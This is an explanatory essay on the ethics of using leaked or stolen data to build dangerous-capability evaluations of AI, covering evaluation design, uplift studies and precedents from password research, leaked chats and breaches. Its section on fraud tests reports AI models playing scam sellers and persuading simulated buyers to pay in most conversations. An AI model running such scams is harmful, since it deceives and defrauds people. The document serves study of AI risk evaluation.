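# Using Illicit Data to Build Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI: Ethics and Governance

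## Why tests of dangerous AI capabilities may draw on illicit data

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, running a fraud or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. Some of the most realistic material for the tests comes from crimes, such as password lists that hackers posted online, the source code of malicious software and transcripts of scams. Security researchers use the term "illicit data" for data that became available through a hack, an accidental disclosure or an unauthorised leak. They have argued for more than a decade, mostly without AI in mind, about whether and on what terms anyone may study it.

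### How an evaluation is built

Evaluation builders start with a threat model, a structured account of who might misuse an AI model, for what purpose and through which steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how companies work with subject experts to turn a broad worry into detailed scenarios, usually using historical data and expert judgement about what the next model will be able to do. For hacking, the scenario is often a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from choosing a target to doing the damage. The builders then look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers now fail because they lack the skill, since a model's help would matter most there.

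*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* sorts methods for assessing weapons and hacking risks into automated assessments, probing by experts ("red-teaming") and trials with human participants.

Automated assessments need little human supervision, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, so evaluators can run them at scale. The simplest are written questions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format for testing hacking, the model receives tools and an isolated computer and must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text called the flag. More elaborate tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to move through step by step.

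Each task needs an answer key or some other standard of success. Scoring capture-the-flag exercises is almost automatic, since the model either produces the flag or does not. Open-ended work needs expert graders. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a chemical and biological test in which participants write an attack plan and graders mark each element against a rubric, including the estimated probability that the step would succeed.

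A model's score means little unless it is compared with what people can do without the model. Some evaluators use experts for this comparison. Others run an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with the model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The *Threshold Exceedance* design divides non-experts into three groups and tests them over two days. One group plans without the model on the first day and revises with it on the second, and the change in its scores shows how much the model improves an existing plan. Comparing people who had the model from the start with people who planned without it shows how much the model helps in writing a plan from scratch.

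These comparisons often rest on limited evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) tabulates earlier uplift studies. A trial on acquiring an infectious virus had 24 participants, eight per condition, and found no significant effect. A 100-person trial on research tasks for biological threats also found no significant effect. A study of drafting bioweapons acquisition plans did find one, but the table lists no sample size for it.

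### Why companies and governments rely on the results

Despite such weaknesses, companies and governments partly base highly consequential release decisions on test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many developers have published safety frameworks that name a capability threshold and the safeguards that follow if a model reaches it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons-related help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5-Thinking.

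The thresholds extend beyond weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' thresholds, and Meta's include widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). NIST reports that the centre's evaluations this year covered the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

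A test result may not be enough to settle a decision. Amazon's threshold for hacking depends on whether a model gives "material uplift", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the company never defines how much uplift is material. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A test builder might want real material mainly because an artificial test could lead a developer to clear a model that would help a real attacker, or to hold back one that would not.

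### Where illicit data can enter

Illicit data can enter an evaluation in four ways: as task content, as the ground truth for scoring (the known facts an evaluator checks answers against), as material that makes the test environment realistic, and as a record of what real criminals do.

A test of whether a model can break into a company's network could use illicit data in several ways. The task itself might include leaked malware, with the model asked to write a new variant. If one step is guessing passwords, the builder could check the guesses against a leaked list, which shows what people really chose. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) describes a precedent outside AI, the password-cracking program OMEN, which its developers tested on leaked lists from MySpace, Facebook and the website RockYou. The simulated network also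 needs employees with plausible accounts and habits, which the builder could copy from a breached company's data.

Evaluation builders use records of criminal behaviour to develop a threat model before they write any tasks. Summaries are often enough for this. The Frontier Model Forum points to past attacks and to a security company's published reports on incidents it has handled. Stolen records offer more detail. Thomas and colleagues describe research on "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee, in which researchers used the services' leaked attack logs because they had no other ground truth on the attacks.

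People who build fraud tests can choose whether to use victims' records. The test in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) needed none. Researchers told ten AI models to play a marketplace seller who takes payment for goods that will never arrive. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, from credulous to guarded, and was scored on whether the buyer paid. This happened in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%, and the experiment cost at most $18. Because the same model played both seller and buyer, the result is good evidence that models will run the scam when asked, but weak evidence about how many people would fall for it.

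Other researchers have used real scams. For *ScamAgents* (2025), five raters compared 50 AI-written scam calls with 50 transcripts of real ones and scored the AI slightly lower on persuasiveness, 3.6 against 3.9 out of 5. Without the real calls as a baseline, the 3.6 would be hard to interpret. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), which is about detecting scams rather than committing them, mixes model-written conversations with real ones that people had openly posted to scam-report communities, anti-fraud archives and scam-baiting forums. Such data need not be illicit, because a target who posts a scammer's messages has not hacked or leaked anything. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) stayed even further from illicit data. It took ten fraud types from descriptions published by China's Ministry of Public Security,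 invented the scenarios and used placeholders for account numbers and verification codes.

Biology tests seldom rely on stolen data, but their answers can be dangerous. PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting such work. A full set of correct answers on how to make a dangerous pathogen would amount to part of a manual. Weapons treaties and national security law also limit what researchers may test or publish. Evaluators therefore often substitute a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, or a proxy question about knowledge close to a dangerous step but not the step itself. They then have to show that success on the substitute predicts success on the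 real task.

### Four kinds of material that people confuse

Thomas and colleagues define data of illicit origin as data that became available through the exploitation of a vulnerability in a computer system, an unintended disclosure by the data's owner, or an unauthorised leak by someone with access. The definition is wider than theft because it includes data that a company exposed by mistake, even if nobody stole it. It also does not depend on how the current holder obtained the data, so the RockYou password list is still illicit data when a researcher downloads it without hacking anyone.

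Breached data is illicit data about people or organisations, such as a password list or a customer database. People debating evaluations often fail to distinguish it from three other kinds of material, which raise different questions.

| Material | Example | Main ethical question |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked data | The RockYou password list | Consent: the people in it never agreed to this use |
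| Code that criminals wrote | Source code of Mirai, which hijacks internet-connected devices | Spread: another copy may put a working tool in new hands |
| Lawful but hazardous information | Expert advice on growing a dangerous virus | Spread: a reader may learn the step he lacked |
| Contraband | Indecent images of children | Legality: possession itself is a crime, whatever the purpose |

The distinction matters because a safeguard that addresses one question may not address another. Removing names from a password list protects the people in it, but a virology protocol has no names to remove. Secure storage limits the spread of malware but does not make contraband lawful to hold. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the law generally made no research exemption for indecent images of children, and that every viewing counts as further abuse of the victim.

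One dataset can contain several kinds of illicit data. When hackers leaked the database of the criminal forum w0rm.ws, they exposed its members' personal data along with exploits and other hacking material. Anyone building an evaluation from such a dataset has to sort it item by item.

### Ethics boards and the Menlo Report

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research before it begins. American universities usually call it an institutional review board (IRB), while other countries call it a research ethics board or research ethics committee. Many boards were created in response to revelations of unethical medical research. In the United States, they enforce the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects, as the textbook Bit by Bit explains. A board can demand changes to a study. It can also waive the consent requirement if the risk to subjects is minimal,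 the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform the subjects afterwards. A waiver is usually the only realistic option for research on a leaked list of millions of passwords.

Computer research fits this system badly. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who studies a password list meets nobody, and a board may conclude that no human subject is involved. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, proposed a different test: whether the research could harm people, even people who are not its subjects. The US Department of Homeland Security had commissioned the work after ethical failures by security researchers. Its authors kept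 three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth on law and the public interest. Applied to an evaluation, they come to this:

- Respect for persons: obtain informed consent, or ask a board for a waiver and protect the people whose data the test uses.
- Beneficence: weigh the probable harm to everyone affected against the benefit to society, and reduce the harm where possible.
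- Justice: share burdens and benefits fairly, and do not pick on a group because its data is easy to get.
- Respect for law and public interest: check which laws apply, be open about methods and results, and answer for the consequences.

The principles can conflict. Openness about methods favours publishing an evaluation in full, but *The Menlo Report* itself warns that malicious actors use published research. For a biology answer key, the risk of misuse seems to matter more than openness.

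The Menlo guidance is also voluntary. It addresses both corporate and academic researchers but recommends no means of enforcement. Because the Common Rule grew out of conditions on federally funded research, a company that pays for its own evaluation may never face an outside board. Thomas and colleagues found that, even for academics, the Menlo guidance did not address some problems with illicit data. Researchers have offered their own justifications, such as that a leaked dataset is already public.

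## The case for using breached data that is already public

Password researchers have used stolen passwords for well over a decade, and most treat the practice as normal. Their field is a useful precedent for AI evaluations because they have openly built tests from breached data, published the results and explained why they thought this was acceptable.

### The argument in four premises

The practice grew out of a technical need. A password-cracking program works by guessing, so its developers need to know which passwords are most likely and should be tried first. In *Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (2009), Weir and colleagues used passwords disclosed in earlier breaches. Their program derived patterns from these passwords, such as a word followed by two digits, and assigned each pattern a probability. It then produced guesses from most to least probable. On real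 password sets, it appeared to beat traditional methods.

The case for this kind of work rests on four premises:

1. The data is already public, and nobody can call it back.
2. Attackers already have it and use it.
3. No other source shows as well how people really behave.
4. Defenders learn things from it that help them protect people.

If all four hold, a researcher who neither spreads the data nor identifies anyone in it does little or no further harm and produces a real benefit.

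There is decent evidence for each premise. Anyone can find the RockYou list with a search engine, and attackers can build guessing dictionaries from it. People may misreport their password habits in surveys, whereas a leaked list records what they chose. Less intrusive data exists but is less informative. For example, when Florêncio and Herley studied about 500,000 users in 2007, they measured password strength with a simple score based on length and character types. That score didn't show how well the passwords would resist a modern cracking program.

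Leaked passwords have also helped defenders. Weir's group later ran standard cracking attacks on leaked lists, including RockYou's 32 million passwords. They found that the entropy formula in NIST's password guidance, meant to estimate how hard a password is to guess, was not an effective measure of security. They probably could not have shown this without real passwords.

### How password researchers defended their choices

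Thomas and colleagues collected the explanations that leading password studies gave for using breached data. Weir's group acknowledged that the password lists contained private data even though they were public. The group treated every list as confidential and offered copies only to legitimate researchers who agreed to follow accepted ethical standards. In a later paper, the group called it a "mixed blessing" that nobody could study bank account passwords until someone breached a bank and published the data.

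Kelley and colleagues (2012) combined two leaked lists with passwords from an online survey. They argued that research on public lists did not increase the harm to users, as long as nobody tried to connect the passwords to real identities. Attackers could use the same lists to build their tools, so system administrators would benefit from research that led to better password rules. Ur and colleagues (2015) took the same view when they used three leaked lists to compare real-world cracking with the methods in the research literature.

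Das and colleagues (2014) studied how people reuse passwords across websites. They worked only with email addresses that had been hashed, or scrambled by a one-way function. They conceded that the ethics of using such data was under debate, but cited earlier studies that had used the same lists and their ethics board's approval. That approval, however, was for a survey they also ran, as was Kelley's. Dürmuth and colleagues (2015), who developed OMEN, also cited earlier studies and the public status of the lists, and said they had handled the data carefully.

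Bonneau (2012) was stricter. He took care not to release any user data that was not already public, and he ruled out collecting passwords in readable form. Thomas and colleagues infer from his argument that it is unethical to leak a password database or to make a leaked one easier to get. The defence that password researchers give is therefore much stronger for studying a leaked list than for passing one on.

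### Leaked chats and diplomatic cables

Researchers have applied similar reasoning to other leaks. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang that encrypted organisations' files and charged them for the key. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) searched the chats for Bitcoin addresses and found 666. They read the ten messages before and after each mention to work out what the address was for, such as salary or ransom payments.

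They then used these addresses to look for ransoms missing from public records. Conti shared its proceeds with the affiliates who carried out attacks, and 17 of 32 known ransom addresses had immediately split the money between two wallets by an exact percentage. The researchers looked for other addresses that had split their money this way, in multiples of 5%, and had sent some of it on to an address in the leak. Nearly all the money also had to come from a low-risk currency exchange or from one cluster of addresses that had paid many known ransoms. They found 75 addresses that had received $83.9 million in likely payments to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk. The researchers inferred this total from payment patterns, without confirmation from victims, but it was several times what public datasets had recorded.

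Gray and colleagues asked whether a leak should rule out every later use of the data, and decided that the benefits of using it outweighed a minimal increase in risk. The Conti chats were already widely available, the participants used pseudonyms, and the team found no personally identifiable information in the part it analysed. The team did not try to identify anyone, and it left out the real names of Conti members even where these were already public.

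Conti is an easier case than RockYou, because the people in the chats were running a criminal business, while RockYou's users had only signed up to a website. The Conti case also shows that analysing a public leak can create new information. The team published its labelled addresses, so anyone can now look up which ones Conti used for salaries. These labels probably help investigators more than criminals, but labelling breached customer records in a similar way could help criminals more.

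Political scientists have had the same argument about the American diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning leaked to WikiLeaks in 2010. In *Who's Afraid of WikiLeaks?*, Michael (2015) concluded that none of the methodological, ethical or legal objections to using them was a serious obstacle. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, he wrote that the cables show American diplomats spending a disproportionate share of their negotiating capital on concessions for a few industries, at the public's expense. The cables also record why some negotiations failed, which scholars can seldom learn otherwise. He conceded that none of the resulting research was earth-shaking.

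O'Loughlin (2016) agreed with him in *The Perils of Self-Censorship in Academic Research in a Wikileaks World*, and described how his own team had compared leaked military logs of the war in Afghanistan with an existing database of violent events. The team found that the two matched well by province and over time. It gave instructions that would let anyone who obtained a copy of the logs repeat the analysis, but did not repost the logs themselves.

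O'Loughlin also pointed out that the US military had given similar logs to selected academics, and asked whether it mattered how a researcher got them. If the records are acceptable from the military but not from WikiLeaks, the objection seems to be to the leak rather than to any harm from reading them. One possible answer is that an authorised release lets the owner remove names first.

The argument for using the cables does not easily apply to breached data about private people. The cables reveal how a government behaves, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that transparency about states and companies may bring an extra public benefit by checking their power, a benefit that a customer database does not offer.

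### Five justifications and their weaknesses

Thomas and colleagues sorted the explanations they found into five justifications and criticised each. The table shows which of these they identified in the password studies. They did not code Bonneau's work.

| Study | Justifications | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weir, 2009 | Necessary data | Confidential storage; copies only for legitimate researchers |
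| Kelley, 2012 | Not the first; public data; no additional harm; fight malicious use | No link to real identities |
| Das, 2014 | Not the first; public data; fight malicious use | Hashed email addresses |
| Ur, 2015 | Public data; no additional harm; fight malicious use | No identities revealed |
| Dürmuth, 2015 | Not the first; public data; no additional harm; fight malicious use | Careful storage; no actual passwords revealed |

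Some authors argue that their use of breached data must be ethical because peer-reviewed studies have already used the same data. Thomas and colleagues consider this "not the first" argument a poor one. Some published work is unethical by current standards, and each new use of the data needs its own justification.

Following precedent still has some value. If every team tests its program on RockYou, readers can compare the results, and no team needs to obtain newly breached data. But precedent is only a good guide if the earlier researchers thought carefully about the ethics, and they may not have. *The Provenance Problem* (Darnton, 2021) examined 64 peer-reviewed articles that apparently used leaked American cables. None expressed ethical reservations or offered a moral justification for using them.

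The claim that anything a researcher does with public data is ethical is too broad, as two websites that held leaked passwords show. LeakedSource sold access to the passwords to anyone, and the authorities shut it down and arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their own details have leaked and never gives out passwords. Thomas and colleagues consider Have I Been Pwned ethical and LeakedSource clearly unethical. They add that new techniques can identify people in a dataset that looked anonymous when it was released.

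A weaker version of the claim is defensible. The fact that the data is already public limits how much extra damage one researcher can do, but it does not mean that the people in the data consented to its use.

One argument for using breached data is that criminals already use it, so defenders need it to fight malicious use. Thomas and colleagues accept this argument if the research prevents or reduces harm without creating greater harm. But password research also improves attacks. OMEN outperformed the best password crackers of its day, and criminals can read the paper too. Researchers can reply that nobody can measure a password's resistance to attack without reproducing the attack. That seems right, but the research only helps if its results reach someone who can act on them, such as an administrator who sets password rules or an AI developer who decides on a model's safeguards.

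**Necessary data.** This may be the best of the five justifications, though oddly only Weir's group relied on it. Thomas and colleagues say it might be a good justification if the work brings enough benefit and causes no additional harm. Necessity alone is not enough, since a study can need stolen data to answer a question that hardly matters.

Researchers can also overstate their need for leaked data. Darnton found that half of the 60 articles that cited identifiable cables cited just one, out of roughly a quarter of a million. He accepts that a single document can be very important, but finds the pattern perplexing where authors give no reason for it. Other sources are sometimes enough. Two researchers decided against using leaked data from the crowdfunding site Patreon, partly because they could collect what they needed from its public pages. An anonymised collection, like the 70 million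 passwords Bonneau analysed, can show how many people share a password. But a guessing program has to learn from the passwords themselves, so researchers have a fairly strong claim to need leaked data for that purpose.

One argument is that using the data does no additional harm, because the theft and the leak have already done the damage. Thomas and colleagues reply that this is true only if the researchers identify nobody, and that the researchers may also need to store the data securely. Unlike viewing an image of child abuse, running a program over millions of passwords does not in itself injure anyone, but how much risk another copy of the data creates is an open question.

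### MAYA, a benchmark built on eight leaks

Researchers still rely on these arguments. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) observes that studies use leaked passwords even though this means benefiting from the work of malicious actors. Academics in some other fields are more hesitant. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), on research into far-right extremism, notes that journalists and activists quickly took up hacked datasets, while academics used them considerably less.

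*MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI models that guess passwords, comes close to being a dangerous-capability evaluation. The models are specialised programs, not general-purpose systems, but the benchmark measures a skill that attackers want. The researchers rebuilt six published models and tested them on eight leaked lists, which date from 2009 to 2016 and contain about 126 million passwords in total. The lists include those from RockYou, LinkedIn, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the infidelity site Ashley Madison.

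The researchers set aside a fifth of each list for testing and removed duplicates from that part. They then deleted every test password from the training data so that a model could not score by repeating passwords it had memorised. Each model made up to 500 million guesses, and its score was the share of test passwords it guessed correctly. The experiments took over 15,000 hours of computing.

The best model, FLA, guessed 49% of the test passwords on average. It is a neural network that builds a password one character at a time. PassGPT, which uses the design of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, guessed 37%, and the other four managed between 9% and 15%. Several findings are useful to defenders:

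- Unusual passwords were not safe. FLA guessed 47% of the rare ones, possibly because many are slight variations on common ones.
- Length helped a great deal. FLA guessed 73% of passwords with four to seven characters but only about 12% of those with eleven or twelve.
- Strict rules seemed to help too. FLA guessed 60% of the RockYou passwords but 32% of those from 000webhost, a web-hosting company that apparently required a mix of letters and digits.
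- Attackers do not need a leak from their target. When FLA trained on a list from one culture and guessed passwords from another, it still got 23%.

These figures support the premise that real data is hard to replace. A score on invented passwords would measure how well a model imitates whoever invented them.

In a short ethics statement, Corrias and colleagues consider the use of leaked data ethical, in line with earlier research, for four reasons: the datasets are public; using them causes no additional harm; the team used no email addresses, phone numbers or usernames that could link a password to a person; and the data is essential for advancing research. Three of these reasons, along with the appeal to earlier research, are among the justifications that Thomas and colleagues had catalogued and criticised eight years earlier.

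Leaving out the identifiers is the most substantial of the four, since a password is hard to use against its owner if nobody knows which account it opens. Some risk remains because people put names and other personal details in their passwords. The statement does not mention secure storage or review by an ethics board, and it asserts that there is no additional harm without giving an estimate. The claim that the data is essential may also weaken over time, as Corrias and colleagues themselves suggest that some models' output could serve as synthetic data.

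After nine years or more, many users have probably changed their passwords and most interested attackers probably have copies, so using the lists adds little risk. But a list from 2009 is a poor guide to how people choose passwords today. A fresh leak would be more informative but also more dangerous, so it is often harder to claim that using data adds no harm when there is a good case for needing it.

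### How much harm one more copy adds

A rough calculation can test the claim of no additional harm. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a research team downloads a leaked list of 1,000,000 accounts, with usernames and passwords, and that:

- 5% of the passwords still work, which leaves 50,000 usable accounts;
- the team's copy has a 1% chance of leaking;
- 10% of the attackers who would then get it do not already have the list.

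The expected number of newly exposed accounts is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 50.

"Newly exposed" is a simplification, because the other 90% of attackers could already open all 50,000 accounts. The last factor discounts for that earlier exposure. The risk is also more uneven than the average suggests. In 99 cases out of 100 nothing leaks, and in the remaining case the leak is equivalent to exposing 5,000 accounts.

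On these numbers, "little additional harm" would be a fair description, though the harm is not zero. Fifty accounts is a thousandth of the 50,000 that were already at risk, and the benefit of a study that led one large website to adopt better password rules could easily outweigh the added harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For a fresh breach, where half the passwords still work and 60% of attackers have no copy, the same calculation gives 3,000 accounts. If the team deletes usernames and all other identifiers before storing the list, the figure falls close to zero, because a thief would not know which accounts to try the passwords on. Removing identifiers, as MAYA did, therefore matters more than whether the data is already public.

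The risk also grows with the number of copies. If 100 teams each keep the list and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 63%. The expected exposure, counting only the first leak, rises to about 3,170 accounts, although each team could correctly report an expected exposure of 50 accounts from its own copy. A long line of earlier studies can therefore increase the total risk, contrary to what the "not the first" argument implies.

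The sum also leaves out several kinds of harm. People reuse passwords, so one working password may open accounts on other sites, and even an expired one can help an attacker guess its replacement. Revealing that someone had an Ashley Madison account may harm them more than revealing their password. The published research may improve criminals' tools even if the data never leaks. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such research may encourage people to collect or use more illicit data. Some people on the list would object to strangers studying their stolen passwords, even if nobody ever broke into their accounts.

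## The case for refusing breached data

Some researchers have turned down breached data they could easily have used, mainly for reasons other than the risk of a second leak. In October 2015 hackers broke into Patreon, a crowdfunding website specialising in long-term funding, and someone posted the site's entire contents online. Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson, who study crowdfunding, had wanted Patreon's data since that summer. *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (Poor and Davidson, 2016) explains why they decided not to use it.

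### Why two researchers declined the Patreon data

Before the hack, the researchers had planned to use a scraper, a program that automatically visits and saves web pages. They could not find a way to list every project on the site, and Patreon did not answer their email. Any sample they scraped would have been incomplete, so they could not have been certain of their conclusions. The leak, about 15 gigabytes, solved that problem, but it also contained private messages, email addresses, passwords and the code that ran the site.

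At first, one of the two thought the data was now as public as a newspaper archive, while the other thought using it would breach several ethical criteria. They asked on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, where a few people said they would not use the data and nobody said they would use it without reservations.

They found three reasons in favour: the data was public, they hoped their work would serve the public, and they could not get this data in any other way. They found six against:

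1. They could not reliably separate public from private information in the files.
2. They might see private data while cleaning the files.
3. Using the data might legitimise a crime.
4. It would violate the users' expectation of privacy.
5. The users had not consented.
6. They wanted this data but did not need it, because they could collect other data ethically.

The first two reasons apply to a leak that mixes public pages with private messages. A trusted third party could have dealt with both by extracting only the project pages, but the next three reasons would still apply.

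The sixth reason is that Poor and Davidson did not need the breached data. They say they could gather "all or most" of the same data by more accepted means, and Thomas and colleagues take this to mean that scraping the public site would have been enough. But by Poor and Davidson's own account, scraping gave them an incomplete sample, and scrapers often violate a website's terms of service. They gave up better evidence for weaker evidence, which makes their refusal more impressive but also shows that researchers who say they don't need breached data can mean only that they can manage without it.

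They also considered whether they could claim the latitude that journalists have with leaked documents. They decided that journalism has well-established codes and some public acceptance of its role, which data science lacks. Edward Snowden also broke the law in the hope of stopping a greater wrong, but the Patreon hack served no greater good.

### Consent

The consent argument holds that stealing data does not cancel the terms on which people provided it. *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*, by Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, records the positions of five security researchers who debated the use of stolen data at a 2012 workshop. David Dittrich, a lead author of the Menlo Report, wrote afterwards that stolen private data on a public website "is still private data". He relied on the American regulations, which define private information partly by what a person could reasonably expect when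 providing it. On this view, the passwords stolen from RockYou are still private because its users expected them to stay secret.

This view was Dittrich's own, though later writers often attribute it to the whole panel, which was divided. Joseph Bonneau thought stolen datasets were too valuable to science to ignore, and proposed safeguards such as removing usernames. Sonia Chiasson would accept their use only if the victims faced no conceivable harm. She also asked whether researchers should try to get consent afterwards, since they probably have the victims' email addresses.

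Dittrich's argument may not cover a password list without usernames, because the regulations protect only identifiable information. Stuart Schechter made an argument that does not depend on identification. He imagined researchers using leaked emails to find out whether men with erectile dysfunction were especially fond of Barry Manilow. Nobody would be named or harmed, but the people who wrote the emails might still object. Schechter proposed that researchers go ahead only if they could reasonably expect the great majority of victims to consent and the social benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

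The best reply is that an ethics board can waive consent for low-risk studies. Chiasson's idea of asking for consent afterwards would probably work badly, because an email from a stranger who has your stolen password would look like another scam. Schechter's own test would probably also permit much password research, since most people would presumably accept an anonymous count of common passwords that improved security, and a survey could check whether they would.

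The reply works for low-risk research, but only if someone independent grants the waiver. Dittrich insisted that researchers have no right to exempt themselves by declaring the data public, because self-regulation has failed before.

### What happened after the Ashley Madison breach

The Ashley Madison leak shows why victims' expectations matter even after their data is released. In August 2015, hackers released records from the website, which was for people seeking affairs. According to The Research Whisperer, a blog about academic research, the records included more than 30 million email addresses, as well as names, payment histories and sexual orientations. People then set out to expose the site's users. *Ethical conundrums* reports that the exposure led to broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

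*Ethical conundrums* found only one academic paper that used the data and concluded that academics had largely avoided it. That understates the use, since The Research Whisperer had listed five papers in 2018. They differed greatly in how closely they looked at individuals:

- Chohaney and Panozzo grouped users by metropolitan area and compared the areas' affluence. They described the suicides and other harms, and published nothing that would identify a user.
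- Grieser, Li and Simonov used email domains to estimate what share of a company's staff had accounts, and compared this with corporate fraud. Their ethics board exempted the study, which named no companies.
- Chen, Xia and Zhang used the same method to study companies' financing costs, and did not discuss ethics.
- Arfer and Jones compared membership of the site with voter registration records. Their board also certified the study as exempt, although Arfer understood that the full committee had reviewed it and consulted a lawyer at length.
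- Griffin, Kruger and Maturana identified chief executives and chief financial officers in the data and compared the results with their companies' infractions. They said that lawyers considered this permissible because the press had the same access.

The last study is the hardest to defend because the team searched for particular people, so it could not claim to do no additional harm. A lawyer's opinion that the search was legal does not address that objection.

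Aggregate results are safer but can still cause harm. Bioethics Today's *Ashley Madison & Using Stolen Data* points out that reporting the share of an employer's staff who use sex sites can stigmatise everyone who works there. It argues that a study of identifiable people needs both their consent and an ethics board's approval, even when their names are already public.

### Legitimacy, and the botnet that offered its data to science

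The second argument is that respectable researchers who use stolen data may make the theft look acceptable, give others a reason to steal more, and become complicit themselves. Kenneally (2015), in *How to Throw the Race to the Bottom*, warned that unrestricted use legitimises the acts that exposed the data, but she thought a ban equally undesirable because it would threaten the evidence behind policy on matters such as health and law enforcement. Dittrich worried that people would steal data to supply researchers. The Research Whisperer feared that unethical researchers would pay hackers to obtain what they wanted and publish it.

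These are predictions, but one real case is similar. In 2012 an anonymous operator took control of about 420,000 internet-connected devices that had default passwords or none. The operator used this network, the Carna botnet, to scan every address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system. *Internet Census 2012*, the operator's report, describes the project as research and releases all the data "into the public domain for further study".

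Several groups accepted the offer. Carnegie Mellon's computer security team, CERT, explained how researchers could use the data and said that, as far as CERT could tell, it contained no personal information. Others tested the data's quality. CAIDA's *Carna Botnet Scans* describes a check by an internet measurement centre in San Diego, which monitors a large "darknet", a range of addresses that no device uses. The centre saw a surge of probes between April and September 2012 that matched the botnet's logs, which confirmed that the scan had happened. But the logs wrongly listed many of the darknet's addresses as active, probably because intermediary servers called proxies had answered in their place. If the rest of the internet was similar, this fault could affect about 3% of the logs in two of the datasets.

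Another check, a bachelor's project by Maan (2014), was more favourable. For one block of 65,536 addresses, it compared local measurements with the botnet's records of which addresses had responded, and about 94% matched. Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann, however, found numerous technical problems. They concluded that the scan had been unethical because it made no technical contribution, though they had used its data to reach that conclusion.

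The researchers Malécot and Inoue studied the botnet's probes of their monitoring network and unexpectedly found that the source addresses formed a list of devices that anyone could break into. They kept the list confidential while they looked for an ethical way to deal with it.

Thomas and colleagues judge that researchers did not need the Carna data when it came out, because they could legally run their own scans and get better results. The data is now mainly useful for comparisons with the internet of 2012. Researchers who used it for anything else gave a criminal the scientific recognition he seems to have wanted, and got little in return. There is no good evidence that this encouraged imitators. The criminals behind Mirai broke into devices in much the same way in 2016, but they did not need academic attention to motivate them.

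### How far the comparison with Nazi experiments carries

Medical researchers argued about whether to use unethically obtained data long before databases were leaked. Nazi doctors immersed concentration camp prisoners in icy water to study hypothermia, and many died. Lynn Gillam, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, writes that scientific papers cited the results from the 1950s to the 1980s without indicating what they were. She also rejects the convenient answer that evil experiments must produce useless data, arguing that some of the Nazi data was sound enough to use. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, are more doubtful that the data is sound, because nobody can ethically repeat the experiments to check it.

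In the late 1980s the hypothermia expert Robert Pozos and the ethicist Arthur Caplan held a conference on the question at the University of Minnesota. According to a George Washington University blog, some attendees thought the data could be used if there was no other way to save a life. Caplan thinks that using tainted information adds to its legitimacy, so anyone who cites it must take care to explain its history. Pozos had used the data and argued for its use. By 1992 he had decided that scientists should have access to it but should not cite it, and he stopped using it in his own work.

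Farahani and Janhonen explain why using the data might make a researcher complicit even though the crime is over. A researcher who builds on the data implicitly endorses how the doctors obtained it, and failing to denounce their methods is another form of complicity. Farahani and Janhonen distinguish a researcher who knowingly chooses the dataset from a patient who later benefits from the research. They would still permit some uses for life-threatening conditions, with approval from a board that includes representatives of the victims.

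*The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* gives the strongest reply. It argues that a causal link to past wrongdoing does not make today's research unethical, and that using the results is required when the benefits are great enough. Arfer and Jones defended their Ashley Madison study similarly. They raised the Nazi comparison themselves and argued that since nobody can undo the past, researchers should get what value they can from it.

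*Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?* (Douglas, 2018) concludes that internet researchers face the same problems as researchers in other fields who use such information. The arguments do seem to have the same structure, but their weight differs. Stealing a password list is far less grave than murdering a prisoner, so the charge of complicity is much weaker. The claim of necessity is often weaker too, because researchers can sometimes collect equivalent data lawfully, as the Carna case shows.

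However, the case for refusal is stronger for breached data in two respects. Hackers are still stealing databases and could respond to demand, whereas the regime that ran the camps is gone. And most victims of a breach are alive and can still be hurt by what researchers do with the stolen data.

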